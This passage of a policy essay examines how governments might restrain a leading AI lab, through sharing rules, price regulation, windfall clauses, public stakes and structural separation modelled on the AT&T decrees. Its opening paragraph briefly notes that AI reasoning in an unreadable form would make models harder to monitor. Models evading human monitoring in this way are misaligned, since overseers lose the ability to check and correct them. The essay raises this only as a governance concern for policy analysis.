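The conflict may be less severe than this suggests, for two reasons. First, a leader with six months to spare may not use them for safety, especially if the same six months could put it permanently ahead. Second, a lab that has to share gains less from being first. The AI Futures Project gives the example of AI that reasons in a form people can't read, which would make models harder to monitor but might make them more capable. If only government auditors can see a company's research, the company has a reason to develop such a model and then persuade the auditors that it is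 safe. The company has little reason to take that risk if competitors can also see the research and copy it at once.

Much therefore depends on whether the sharing rule also limits speed. Internal model transparency relies on incentives alone, which might be too weak when customers will pay billions for the same models. AI 2040 limits the pace of research directly and uses transparency to check compliance. Patel's 90-day rule is a modest combination that requires the leader to wait as well as share. Leaving one careful lab well ahead might be safer for a while than sharing without any limit on speed, but everyone would depend on that lab to remain careful.

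Labs that agreed on a limit among themselves could break antitrust law. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026) considers a bare agreement to restrain innovation unlikely to work and prefers a standard-setting body, which courts usually tolerate unless it is cover for a cartel. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls "a ruse".

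## What would controlling the leader's prices or profits achieve?

A duty to share a model does little if the lab can charge any price. American utility regulators usually set prices through cost-of-service regulation. They work out what the service costs, add a fair return for investors, and let the company collect that much. The method suits a company whose costs change slowly and which sells nearly everything it makes. A leading AI lab differs on both counts, and the second difference is harder to fix.

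### Setting a price from costs

The regulator starts with the revenue that the company may collect in a year:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating cost covers wages, electricity and other running expenses. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years it lasts. The rate base is what investors have paid for equipment and not yet recovered, and the allowed return is what the regulator lets them earn on it.

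Suppose a hypothetical lab has operating costs of $60 billion a year, depreciation of $40 billion and a rate base of $200 billion, on which the regulator allows an 8% return. Its allowed revenue is 60 + 40 + 0.08 × 200 = $116 billion. If it sells 5 × 10¹⁶ tokens a year, the price is $2.32 per million tokens.

Some of these inputs are guesses. Depreciation of $40 billion assumes that $200 billion of equipment lasts five years. If the chips are obsolete after three, depreciation rises to about $67 billion and the price to $2.85. Regulators had decades of experience with how long a power station runs, but nobody has comparable experience with AI chips.

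The bigger difficulty is that the lab's costs can fall faster than a regulator can set prices. Suppose unit costs halve every eight months, the pace at which better methods have cut training costs. If the hearings (a "rate case") take twelve months, the justified price falls from $2.32 to 2.32 × 2^(−12/8), or about $0.82, by the time they end. The approved price is about 2.8 times the justified price on the day it takes effect.

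If the saving came from running 2.8 times as many tokens through the same chips, and customers bought them all at $2.32, the lab would collect about $328 billion a year against an allowance of $116 billion. A regulator could order a refund afterwards, so it could still limit profit over several years despite slow hearings, but the lab would have an extra $212 billion to spend in the meantime.

### What happened with utilities

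In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that the formula rewards a company for owning more equipment. Suppose the invented lab can raise money at 6% and the regulator allows it to earn 8%. Every extra $100 billion of chips then brings shareholders $2 billion a year, whether or not the lab needs the chips. Software that let the lab manage with $50 billion less in chips would cost shareholders $1 billion a year.

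The evidence that utilities behaved this way is mixed. Studies of American power companies by Léon Courville (1974) and Craig Petersen (1975) found that regulation pushed them to use too much capital, while William Boyes (1976) found no such effect.

A power company that over-invests ends up with an oversized power station, which is wasteful but harmless, whereas an AI lab can use spare chips to train its next model. If income from customers lets a leader buy more chips and the chips widen its lead, as in one of the feedback loops in Sytsma's model, then cost-of-service regulation would guarantee the leader a profit on those purchases. Utility regulators can guard against over-investment by leaving out of the rate base any equipment that is not "used and useful" to customers. To apply this rule to a lab, they would have to decide which chips serve customers and which serve research, even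 though the same chip may do both at different times.

In another 1962 study, George Stigler and Claire Friedland asked whether regulation lowered prices at all. They compared electricity rates between 1912 and 1937 in states with and without utility commissions, allowing for differences in fuel costs, hydroelectric power, incomes and the size of the urban population. They found no significant effect on average rates. They suggested that this was because the utilities had less monopoly power than people supposed, or because commissions could not make a company operate at a chosen combination of price, output and cost.

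Cities in states without a commission could still bargain with power companies over franchises, so the study partly compared two kinds of regulation and doesn't show that price control is useless. But Stigler and Friedland's second explanation applies more strongly to an AI lab, whose costs are much harder for an outsider to judge than those of an electric company in the 1920s.

Britain tried a different fix when it privatised British Telecom in 1984. On the advice of the economist Stephen Littlechild, the government capped the annual rise in the company's regulated prices at RPI − X, where RPI is the rate of retail price inflation and X is a number fixed in advance. X was initially 3, so with inflation at 5%, prices could rise by 2%. Until the next review, the company kept whatever it saved by cutting costs faster than the cap required, and buying unnecessary equipment did not raise the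 price it could charge.

A cap of this kind would remove much of the incentive to hoard chips, but the regulator has to forecast X. If costs halve every eight months, they fall by about 65% a year, so with inflation at 3%, X would have to be about 68. A small error in the forecast compounds quickly. If the regulator set X at that level and progress then slowed so that costs halved only every sixteen months, after two years the invented lab's price would be capped at $0.29 per million tokens, well below its cost of $0.82. If progress sped up instead, the cap would soon be too far above cost to restrain the lab's prices.

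Tokens are also a poor unit to regulate. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever supplies it, but a lab could meet a price cap per token by serving a smaller model or by training the model to use more tokens for each answer. Each new model is a new product, so there is no earlier price from which to subtract X.

### The dispute over regulating AI prices

Narechania and Sitaraman include rate regulation among the tools that governments could use on AI, but their specific proposals for AI are milder. Cloud companies, for example, would have to publish uniform prices and offer them to everyone, but would still set those prices themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss a public option, a service that the government provides alongside private ones, often at a price it sets. That would put pressure on private prices without a regulator having to set them in a rate case.

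Goldstein and Salib think price and quality regulation would be a disaster for AI. Under traditional regulation of this kind, the government lets one company dominate and then decides what it must offer and at what price. This avoids wasteful duplicate investment, but someone has to judge in advance which improvements are worth paying for. Their main objection is that even leading researchers disagree deeply about how to improve AI, so the way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

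Goldstein and Salib's advice to wait draws on work by economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. As they describe that work, innovation is fastest when companies face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from what they invent. Goldstein and Salib think frontier AI may already be near this point.

This argument against price control is persuasive for the market of 2026, where several labs keep overtaking one another. It would be much weaker for a lab with a decisive lead, which is the case where a government might want to control prices. If followers can no longer catch up, the leader's high profits stop being a temporary reward, and on the Aghion–Howitt view too little competition slows innovation as well.

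Price control would not revive the leader's rivals, however, and might put them out of business. Suppose $50 billion of the invented lab's $116 billion goes on developing models, however much it sells. The other $66 billion covers running costs and comes to $1.32 per million tokens. A rival with the same running costs per token, half the development budget and a tenth of the sales would need to charge $6.32 per million to break even. It might survive if the leader charged $7, but not if a regulator held the leader to $2.32.

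### What a low price leaves alone

A price cap doesn't constrain a model that the lab never sells. It may even encourage the lab to sell less, because the lab can earn only the allowed return on chips that serve customers but can earn whatever the next model turns out to be worth by using them for research. Utilities normally have a duty to serve everyone who will pay the approved price, and a similar duty would stop a lab from moving all its chips into research. But the lab could meet that duty by offering last year's model unless the duty also specified which model it had to sell.

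Removing research from the rate base doesn't solve this either. If 40% of the hypothetical lab's costs were for internal research and the regulator excluded them, the price would fall from $2.32 to $1.39. The regulated price would no longer cover the research, but investors could still fund it.

Low prices also leave a company's political and military power largely intact. Goldstein and Salib imagine four giant AI companies in 2045, each taking in $10 trillion a year in a world economy of $672 trillion. The companies have margins of only 1%, so a rate regulator would find nothing to correct, yet Goldstein and Salib describe them as immensely powerful. A low price doesn't make an army that depends on one lab's model for its defences any freer to defy that lab, and it may be why so many institutions came to depend on the model.

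Goldstein and Salib favour regulating AI's larger dangers, such as help with biological weapons or systems that escape control, but they don't think antimonopoly rules are the right tool. They seem to be right, at least about price control.

### The Windfall Clause

Another approach leaves prices alone and shares the profits. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that a company could pay its shareholders normally up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and distribute anything above it to humanity. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a contract in which an AI company would promise, before it had any serious prospect of such profits, to donate a rising share of them for the common good.

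The schedule works like income tax brackets, except that it measures profit as a share of world output. The dollar figures in the table use a world output of $110 trillion.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In today's economy | Share owed on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
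| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

The obligation is small until profits are very large. A company earning $500 billion today would owe $3.9 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It would owe 1% of the $2.412 trillion in the second bracket and 20% of the $2.32 trillion in the third. The total would be about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

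A company can afford to sign because the payment is far off and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the cost at about $650 million, though discounting from 2019 gives closer to $1 billion. That is more than twice what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015, but still affordable for a big technology company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would probably accept the promise for the same reason, since judges assess a corporate decision by its expected cost at the time. The stock options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, for example, eventually brought him more than $5 billion, but they were reasonable pay when granted.

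This also means the best time to sign is early, because a lab that already expects to dominate the world economy would be giving up something valuable, and its shareholders would have better grounds to object.

A windfall clause might also make the AI race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which the winner donates part of its prize, so each company has less to gain from rushing. The modeled companies rarely want to withdraw from the agreement, even after they learn how capable their rivals are.

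*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, is more pessimistic because it considers a later moment, when one developer is about to receive the windfall. The developer can then pay what it owes or break the contract and risk losing in court. If it owed $488 billion and had a 30% chance of losing, breaking the contract would cost it about $146 billion on average, plus legal fees.

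The developer might well win in court. English courts award damages only for losses that both sides could have thought reasonably likely when they signed, and a judge might consider the prospect of earning a share of world output speculative until shortly before the company did so. A court could instead order the developer to keep its promise, but not if the promise was purely a gift, or if keeping it would mean breaking a contract with an honest third party that had bought the technology. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, or having the developer promise shares instead of cash, because courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. The paper presents none of its proposed fixes as foolproof.

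O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall. But companies can adopt the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can go to people in other countries.

The clause may still fail to constrain a leader, however well it is drafted, because it depends on profit and a lab that is racing ahead may not have any. Goldstein and Salib note that frontier labs spend all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, on research and development. A leader could keep doing this, and owe nothing, until nobody could challenge it. In Goldstein and Salib's 2045 scenario, the clause would start at $672 billion of annual profit, so none of the four giant companies, each making $100 billion, would pay anything.

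### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI once had something close to a Windfall Clause. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, with a cap of 100 times their investment for the first round. Any returns above the caps would go to its nonprofit parent. The caps did not restrict the prices OpenAI could charge customers.

OpenAI removed its profit cap when it restructured in October 2025 (eWeek, *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*). SoftBank had made part of a $30 billion investment conditional on the change. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in return. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued them at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* and said the Foundation would get more if the company reached a valuation milestone. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete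 Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit gave up a claim to most of the company's future profits for a 26% stake.

How successful OpenAI becomes will determine which arrangement gives the nonprofit more. For simplicity, suppose the old caps would have let investors collect $1 trillion in total, and ignore the extra shares.

| Total profit paid out over time | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
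|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The shares are worth more in an ordinary success but far less in an extreme one, the case the cap was meant for. The cap also disappeared just as such profits began to look possible. That supports the worry that a company's promise about a distant windfall may not last until the windfall arrives, though here the company renegotiated with state attorneys general rather than simply breaking its word.

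Owning the shares also doesn't guarantee that the money is distributed. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of its holdings.

The Foundation still controls the company, which could matter more than its share of the profits. But *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* argues that four of the eight board members plausibly aren't independent of the business, though OpenAI has determined that they are.

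### Public ownership

In 2026 politicians and AI companies began to discuss giving the public a direct stake. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June to create a much larger one (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Fortune (2026) reports a threshold of $200 million in annual sales. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year.

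Sam Altman met Sanders and supported the general idea but not a 50% stake, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). President Trump also spoke favourably of a "partnership with the American public". By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, under a plan in which other leading labs would do the same. OpenAI's stake would be worth $42.6 billion, and the plan was modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). At the 5% payout that Sanders's office assumes, OpenAI's stake would pay each American about $6 a year.

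A small stake gives the government money but little say, and it creates a conflict of interest. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) points out that the government would profit from the release of models that it might need to restrict. At the time, the White House had just asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model to a few approved partners. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the labs may want a public shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. A government that owned 5% of a lab with a decisive lead would also profit from that lead.

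Sanders's plan would give the public shareholder votes. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan congressional list and confirmed by the Senate, could use its shares to block decisions it thought harmful. Shareholders with enough votes can object to how a lab uses a model internally, which price caps, windfall clauses and dividends don't address. But the commission would have to know about the decision in time, and half the stock may not carry half the votes if the founders hold shares with extra votes. Congress would also have to pass the bill over the objections of companies that don't want to give up half their stock.

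Even then, public ownership might not mean public control. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes for their civic benefits, and Tucker has said that democratic control of AI is a better reason for them than money. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* replies that a few officials deciding technical questions out of public view would be bureaucratic oversight rather than democratic control, and prefers detailed legislation. It adds that Europeans who already fear that Washington could cut off their access to ChatGPT would have more reason to worry if the US government owned part of OpenAI.

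## Should the leader be split up or kept out of other businesses?

Price caps, profit-sharing and public shareholdings all leave the leader's company intact. Structural separation splits up the company's existing businesses, while a line-of-business restriction limits which new ones it may enter. Governments often use both, because a railroad that had sold its coal mines could otherwise buy new ones.

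Splitting up the leader and keeping it out of other businesses both address a conflict of interest, which price control can make worse. Take the lab from the earlier example, which spends $2 to run a task and charges apps $8, and suppose a regulator caps the charge at $3. The lab now earns $1 on each task it sells to an outside app. If its own app spends another $3 and sells the finished service for $12, the lab earns $7. The lab therefore has a strong incentive to give outside apps slow or unreliable service, so that they can't use the cheap model to undercut its own app. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that William Baxter, the Justice Department official who broke up AT&T, believed regulation creates incentives to monopolise that unregulated companies don't have. Taking the app business away removes the incentive,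 so an inspector no longer has to measure how well the lab treats each customer.

Separation also has drawbacks. Engineers in different companies find it harder to coordinate, and if both halves have market power, each adds its own profit margin. Suppose a company makes chips for $2 each and runs the only cloud service that uses them, and customers buy 10 − P units at a price of P dollars.

| Structure | Price to customers | Units sold | Total profit |
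|---|---|---|---|
| One company makes the chips and runs the cloud | $6 | 4 | $16 |
| A chip monopoly sells to a cloud monopoly | $8 | 2 | $12 |
| A chip monopoly sells to many competing clouds | $6 | 4 | $16 |

When the chip maker and the cloud company are separate monopolies, the chip maker charges $6 and the cloud company adds a $2 margin, so customers pay more and the two companies together earn less than if they were one company. When cloud companies compete, that margin disappears, and separation neither raises prices nor reduces total profits in this example. A government should therefore prefer to separate a bottleneck from a business where many firms can compete.

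### Coal and banks

Around 1900, railroads in Pennsylvania owned much of the hard coal they carried. A railroad that ran short of wagons could ship its own coal first, and an independent mine often had no other way to reach its customers. The commodities clause of the 1906 Hepburn Act barred railroads from carrying goods they owned, except timber and supplies for their own operations.

In 1909 the Supreme Court left railroads a way around the rule by holding that a railroad could still carry coal from a genuinely separate company whose shares it owned. This gave railroads a reason to move their mines into subsidiaries. Two years later the Court let the government pursue a claim that the Lehigh Valley Railroad controlled its coal company so completely that the two were really one business.

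American law also separates banking from commerce. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 and later amendments, a company that controls a bank generally can't run an ordinary business such as a supermarket chain. A bank that belonged to a supermarket might refuse credit to competing shops, or use deposits insured by the government to rescue its parent. This separation also has gaps, because Congress exempted certain state-chartered industrial banks. The carmaker BMW owns one. Walmart applied to open one in 2005 but withdrew in 2007 after strong opposition.

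An AI rule would need a similar test of ownership, since AI companies hold large stakes in one another. A bank holding company can generally own up to 5% of the voting shares of a commercial firm. The decree that broke up AT&T defined ownership as more than half of a company's equity, though it also covered companies that AT&T controlled in other ways. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the company. That stake would exceed the banking limit, but under the AT&T definition the government would have to prove that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

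### The 1956 decree: patents without customers

AT&T is the best test of both tools because the US government used them on it twice. By the 1950s AT&T and its subsidiaries (the Bell System) controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones. AT&T's local operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of American telephone equipment. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three competing firms.

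It got neither. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, which had developed radar during the war and later ran a nuclear weapons laboratory. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the military helped AT&T get the case put on hold during the Korean War. The attorney general later invited AT&T to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T offered to license its patents, and the defense secretary backed the company, writing that losing Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". As those talks advanced in early 1954, AT&T's shares rose about 11% more than the wider market could explain, so investors seem to have expected terms favorable to the company.

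The decree of January 1956 left the Bell System whole but confined it to telecommunications. AT&T also had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all American patents then in force, for free to almost anyone who asked. It could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents.

Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on this technology by counting citations, since a new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 other patents from the same year and technology class with as many early citations. Other companies cited both groups at about the same rate until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, they cited the average Bell patent 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 predicted from the matched patents.

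Citations of Bell's patents by young, small companies and individual inventors rose 32%, while those by everyone else rose 6%. Four large companies that already had access to the patents, including General Electric and RCA, did not cite them more often, so it is unlikely that citations rose just because Bell's technology had become more popular.

Almost none of the increase was in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. A manufacturer could now use Bell's inventions but had hardly anyone to sell to, because Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In other industries, Bell controlled neither the customers nor the factories. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing doesn't open a closed market unless the government also changes the market's structure.

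The 17% may also overstate the effect of licensing alone, because the decree kept Bell out of the industries where innovation rose. A startup that built on a Bell patent knew that Bell could not enter its market. If a lab had to share its model but could still copy its customers' successful products, fewer newcomers might enter.

Bell responded to the decree in ways that an AI lab might imitate. Patents issued after January 1956 could still earn royalties, and from early 1955 Bell's applications began to take longer to be granted than comparable ones. A lab that had to license every model it finished by a certain date could delay finishing a model until after that date. Bell also redirected its research towards telephones, the only business it was allowed to keep, while the staff of Bell Labs doubled between 1950 and 1960. Confining an AI lab to the model business could likewise push more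 of its money and talent into improving its models, and a decisive lead would come from better models.

### The 1982 decree and the break-up

AT&T continued to dominate telephone equipment, and in the 1960s new companies complained that it was shutting them out of long-distance service as well. The Justice Department sued again in 1974. The Defense Department again wanted a settlement, but this time Baxter promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982 and completed it on January 1, 1984, almost ten years after the suit began.

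The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) separated the bottleneck, local telephone service, from the businesses that depended on it. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies. It kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and the 1956 restriction no longer applied to it. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on terms "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. They could not offer long-distance or information services, make telephone equipment, or sell anything else that was not a regulated natural monopoly.

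Even the original text needed exceptions. The regional companies could sell telephones, but not make them, and print business directories. AT&T could not publish its own electronic information over its own lines for at least seven years, but it could tell callers the time and weather.

To study innovation after the break-up, Watzinger and Schnitzer took 232 fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents in the decade before the lawsuit, and compared them with 6,144 other fields from the same branches of the patent system. Patenting in the two groups grew in parallel until the settlement. Between 1982 and 1990, American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison fields would predict, an increase of 19% (95% interval: 7% to 31%).

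This time the newcomers had customers. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone apparatus rose from 259 to 403 by 1987. About 63% of the extra patents came from companies that had patented before, which suggests that many capable firms had been waiting for a chance to compete. Breaking up the leader in AI would do less for competition if it had already driven such firms out of business.

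Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that Bell's successor companies did file 24% fewer patents than an unbroken Bell would have, but produced about 16 more highly cited ones a year. Bell had earlier averaged 42.5 highly cited patents a year. Both estimates use a statistical stand-in for the unbroken company, based mostly on the records of IBM and Kodak for total patents, and of General Motors, DuPont and Kodak for highly cited ones. IBM is a questionable comparison because the government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. The overall gain of 1,065 patents doesn't depend on either stand-in and already includes Bell's losses.

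A monopolist may also withhold inventions that threaten its existing income. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because managers thought people would make fewer calls if a machine might record them. An AI leader could have similar reasons to hold back a product.

The break-up, the equal-access duty and the bans came at the same time, so the study supports the package but doesn't show how much each part contributed. There are few other cases to compare it with. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that oil-related patents rose about 15% after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, but they count AT&T as the only monopolist broken up under the same part of American antitrust law in the past hundred years.

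### Asking permission to enter a market

A regional company could escape a ban by showing "no substantial possibility" that it would use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. The Justice Department reviewed each request, and Judge Harold Greene made the final decision. One of his 1984 rulings covered thirteen requests. According to the appeals judge Stephen Williams, the department had promised to report every three years on whether the bans were still necessary. After its first report, several parties asked the court to lift every ban. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1987), Greene kept the bans on long-distance service and manufacturing but let the companies into businesses outside telecommunications. The ban on information services ended in 1991.

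Rubin and Dezhbakhsh (1995), in *Costs of delay and rent‐seeking under the modification of final judgment*, found that the companies eventually got approval for most of their requests. They argue that even if every decision was correct, the delays cost far more than the process could have gained, and lobbying added to that cost. This is strong evidence against reviewing harmless ventures one at a time. But the companies probably asked mainly for permissions they expected to get, so we can infer little from the approval rate about the markets they never tried to enter.

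Congress replaced the decree in 1996 with a law that let the regional companies offer long-distance service once they had opened their local networks to competitors. In 2005 one of them, SBC, bought what remained of AT&T and took its name. By then mobile phones and the internet had changed the market, so the merged company had much less power than the old Bell System. An AI leader that was split up and later reunited might not face such new competition.

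### Cutting chips from the cloud

An AI product depends on several layers of suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman divide them into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, ChatGPT was an application that used the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia had designed and TSMC had made. A government could separate the businesses in any two of these layers.

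Google and Amazon both design AI chips and run clouds. Separating the two businesses would stop a chip designer from reserving its best products for its own cloud during a shortage. But each market has only a few large sellers, so separation risks the double margin in the table. It might also strengthen Nvidia, because Google's and Amazon's chips are among the main alternatives to Nvidia's, and their designers would no longer have an in-house cloud as a guaranteed customer.

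Nvidia is meanwhile expanding towards models. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Cirrone (2026), in *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, describes the deal as a bet on open-source AI at a time when Nvidia's biggest customers are becoming competitors. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. Nvidia could, for example, give more prominence to models that run best on its own chips. It has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

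Blocking a merger is much easier than undoing one after the companies have combined their staff and systems. But a company can often get another company's technology and staff without a merger. Nvidia, for example, licensed the chip company Groq's technology and hired its top executives in a $20 billion deal. According to Stan, officials are reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review. Google made a similar deal with Windsurf's chief executive. A separation rule for AI would have to cover licences and mass hiring as well as share purchases.

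### Cutting the cloud from models

A company that owns both a cloud and a lab can decide which rival labs get computing power, and can use the rent they pay to fund its own models. Separating the two businesses would prevent this. Every lab would also have to rent its computing power from an independent data-centre company, which could be a useful check on a leader. The data-centre company might notice an unusually large training run, report it, and shut down the machines if a court ordered it to.

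However, a cloud company that rents computing power to the leading lab would have reasons to stay quiet. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, which suggests how much a cloud company could lose by upsetting its largest customer. A government that wanted cloud companies to act as a check would have to require reports by law and penalize companies that failed to make them.

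This separation could also hurt the leader's rivals. Google pays for its models partly with profits from other businesses and runs them on its own machines. It has been one of the few companies able to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a rule that took away its computing advantage might leave the leader with one fewer serious rival.

Owning several layers of the AI supply chain hasn't been enough to put a lab ahead. SpaceX has owned the lab xAI since February 2026, runs some of the world's largest AI data centres, and has bought the coding tool Cursor. Yet xAI is not among the three labs that have taken turns in the lead over the past year. Anthropic, which buys much of its computing power from other companies, led in early December. A rule meant to prevent a decisive lead could therefore restrain SpaceX but not the leader if it targeted only vertical integration.

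### Cutting models from applications

Cursor let programmers choose among models from several labs. SpaceX now owns it, has renamed it Grok Build after xAI's Grok models, and has a reason to steer programmers towards Grok. Other labs have a reason to withhold their models, as Anthropic did from Windsurf when it expected OpenAI to buy the company. Keeping labs out of the application business would remove both incentives. It would also stop labs from charging outside apps a high price for a model while selling their own app cheaply.

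The economic case for separation is strongest for applications, because many companies can write them and their margins should stay low. The lab would lose direct experience of how people use its models, which may matter most for teaching the models practical skills that they can't learn from ordinary text.

Finding the boundary is the harder problem. Labs now train models to browse the web and to write and run software, tasks that used to require separate programs. A customer can turn such a model into a coding agent with one instruction. The 1982 decree defined an information service broadly, as a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information" over telecommunications. That covers almost everything a language model does, so a company under the same ban could hardly sell a model.

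A lab would also keep its best model after losing its apps. It would have less revenue, but it could move its product engineers into research. Separating the apps from the lab would protect software companies well but do little about a decisive lead in AI.

### Cutting sales from research

Separating the business of selling a model from its use in AI research comes closest to targeting the source of a decisive lead. This could be done along the lines of the AT&T break-up. A developer would train each model and hand it to a separate operator, which would run it and sell access to everyone on equal terms. The developer's researchers would have to buy access from the operator, just as AT&T had to connect its calls through the regional companies.

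An ordinary sharing rule requires a lab to help its rivals against its own interests. The operator, however, would earn money from every lab that rented the model and gain nothing from keeping one lab ahead. The arrangement would end the leader's private use of its best model without banning AI research.

Requiring a developer to hand its models to a second company would still let it learn from them before the handover. A developer has to run a model constantly while training and testing it, and the same experiments can reveal how to build the next one. Someone would have to decide when testing had turned into research. The transfer would also give thieves a second place to steal the weights from, and the two companies would have to cooperate to fix a dangerous fault.

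A stricter rule would bar every lab from using its frontier models for AI research. This would slow the feedback loop directly, but labs would give up a lot of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before and that most of the speed-up is due to AI, which gives a rough idea of how much a lab would lose. Safety research would slow too unless the rule exempted it, and an exemption would give labs an incentive to relabel other work as safety research. A country that adopted the ban alone would also hold back its own labs while foreign labs continued.

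### Dividing one lab into two

A government could instead divide the leader into competing labs. This would be easier in one respect than dividing a railroad, because each successor could have a complete copy of the model, and only the people, chips and contracts would need dividing. If performance rises with compute to the power of 0.1, the illustrative assumption used earlier, a successor with half the chips would perform about 93% as well as the undivided lab.

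Splitting the leader in two would end one management's exclusive control of the best model. It would not help other labs catch up, since both successors would start far ahead of them. The successors might also race each other instead of pausing for safety. I think the split would be worth that risk only if the main danger came from the people running the leader, or if a government could also limit how fast both successors moved.

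### One model in every market

Older restrictions on entering other businesses worked best when entry required separate factories, licences and staff. A railroad, for example, could not enter the coal trade without mines. A general-purpose model can do legal work, write software and help design a drug without its developer opening a law firm or a drug laboratory, because customers bring the model into those markets.

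A line-of-business ban would also leave the lab with much of the profit. Suppose a law firm charges $100 for a document that costs it $10 to produce with the leader's model, not counting the fee for the model. If no other model could do the work, the lab could charge the firm nearly $90 per document, taking most of its profit without owning a share in it. Banning the lab from legal practice would stop it from competing with the firm directly, but limiting the fee would require other suppliers or some control over price.

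AI labs can leave and re-enter a business unusually quickly because their models are easy to copy. A lab that left the legal business would still have a model capable of legal work and could return within days if the ban lapsed, whereas a steel company that had sold its furnaces would need years to rebuild them. The lab could also give a copy of the model to a nominally independent firm in exchange for most of the revenue. The ban would therefore need to cover such contracts and last as long as the lab's lead.

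### Banning only weapons or political persuasion

A government could bar a leading lab from only the few markets where its power would be especially dangerous. It might forbid the lab to build or operate weapons, or to sell persuasion services to political campaigns. A short list of banned markets avoids hundreds of disputes over harmless products, which were the main burden of the AT&T waivers.

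One reason to keep the leading lab out of weapons is that the government could then act against it more easily. The Defense Department intervened for AT&T in both lawsuits, and in the first it helped save the company from a break-up because the military depended on Bell Labs. An army that relied on a single lab for its weapons would have an even stronger reason to protect that lab.

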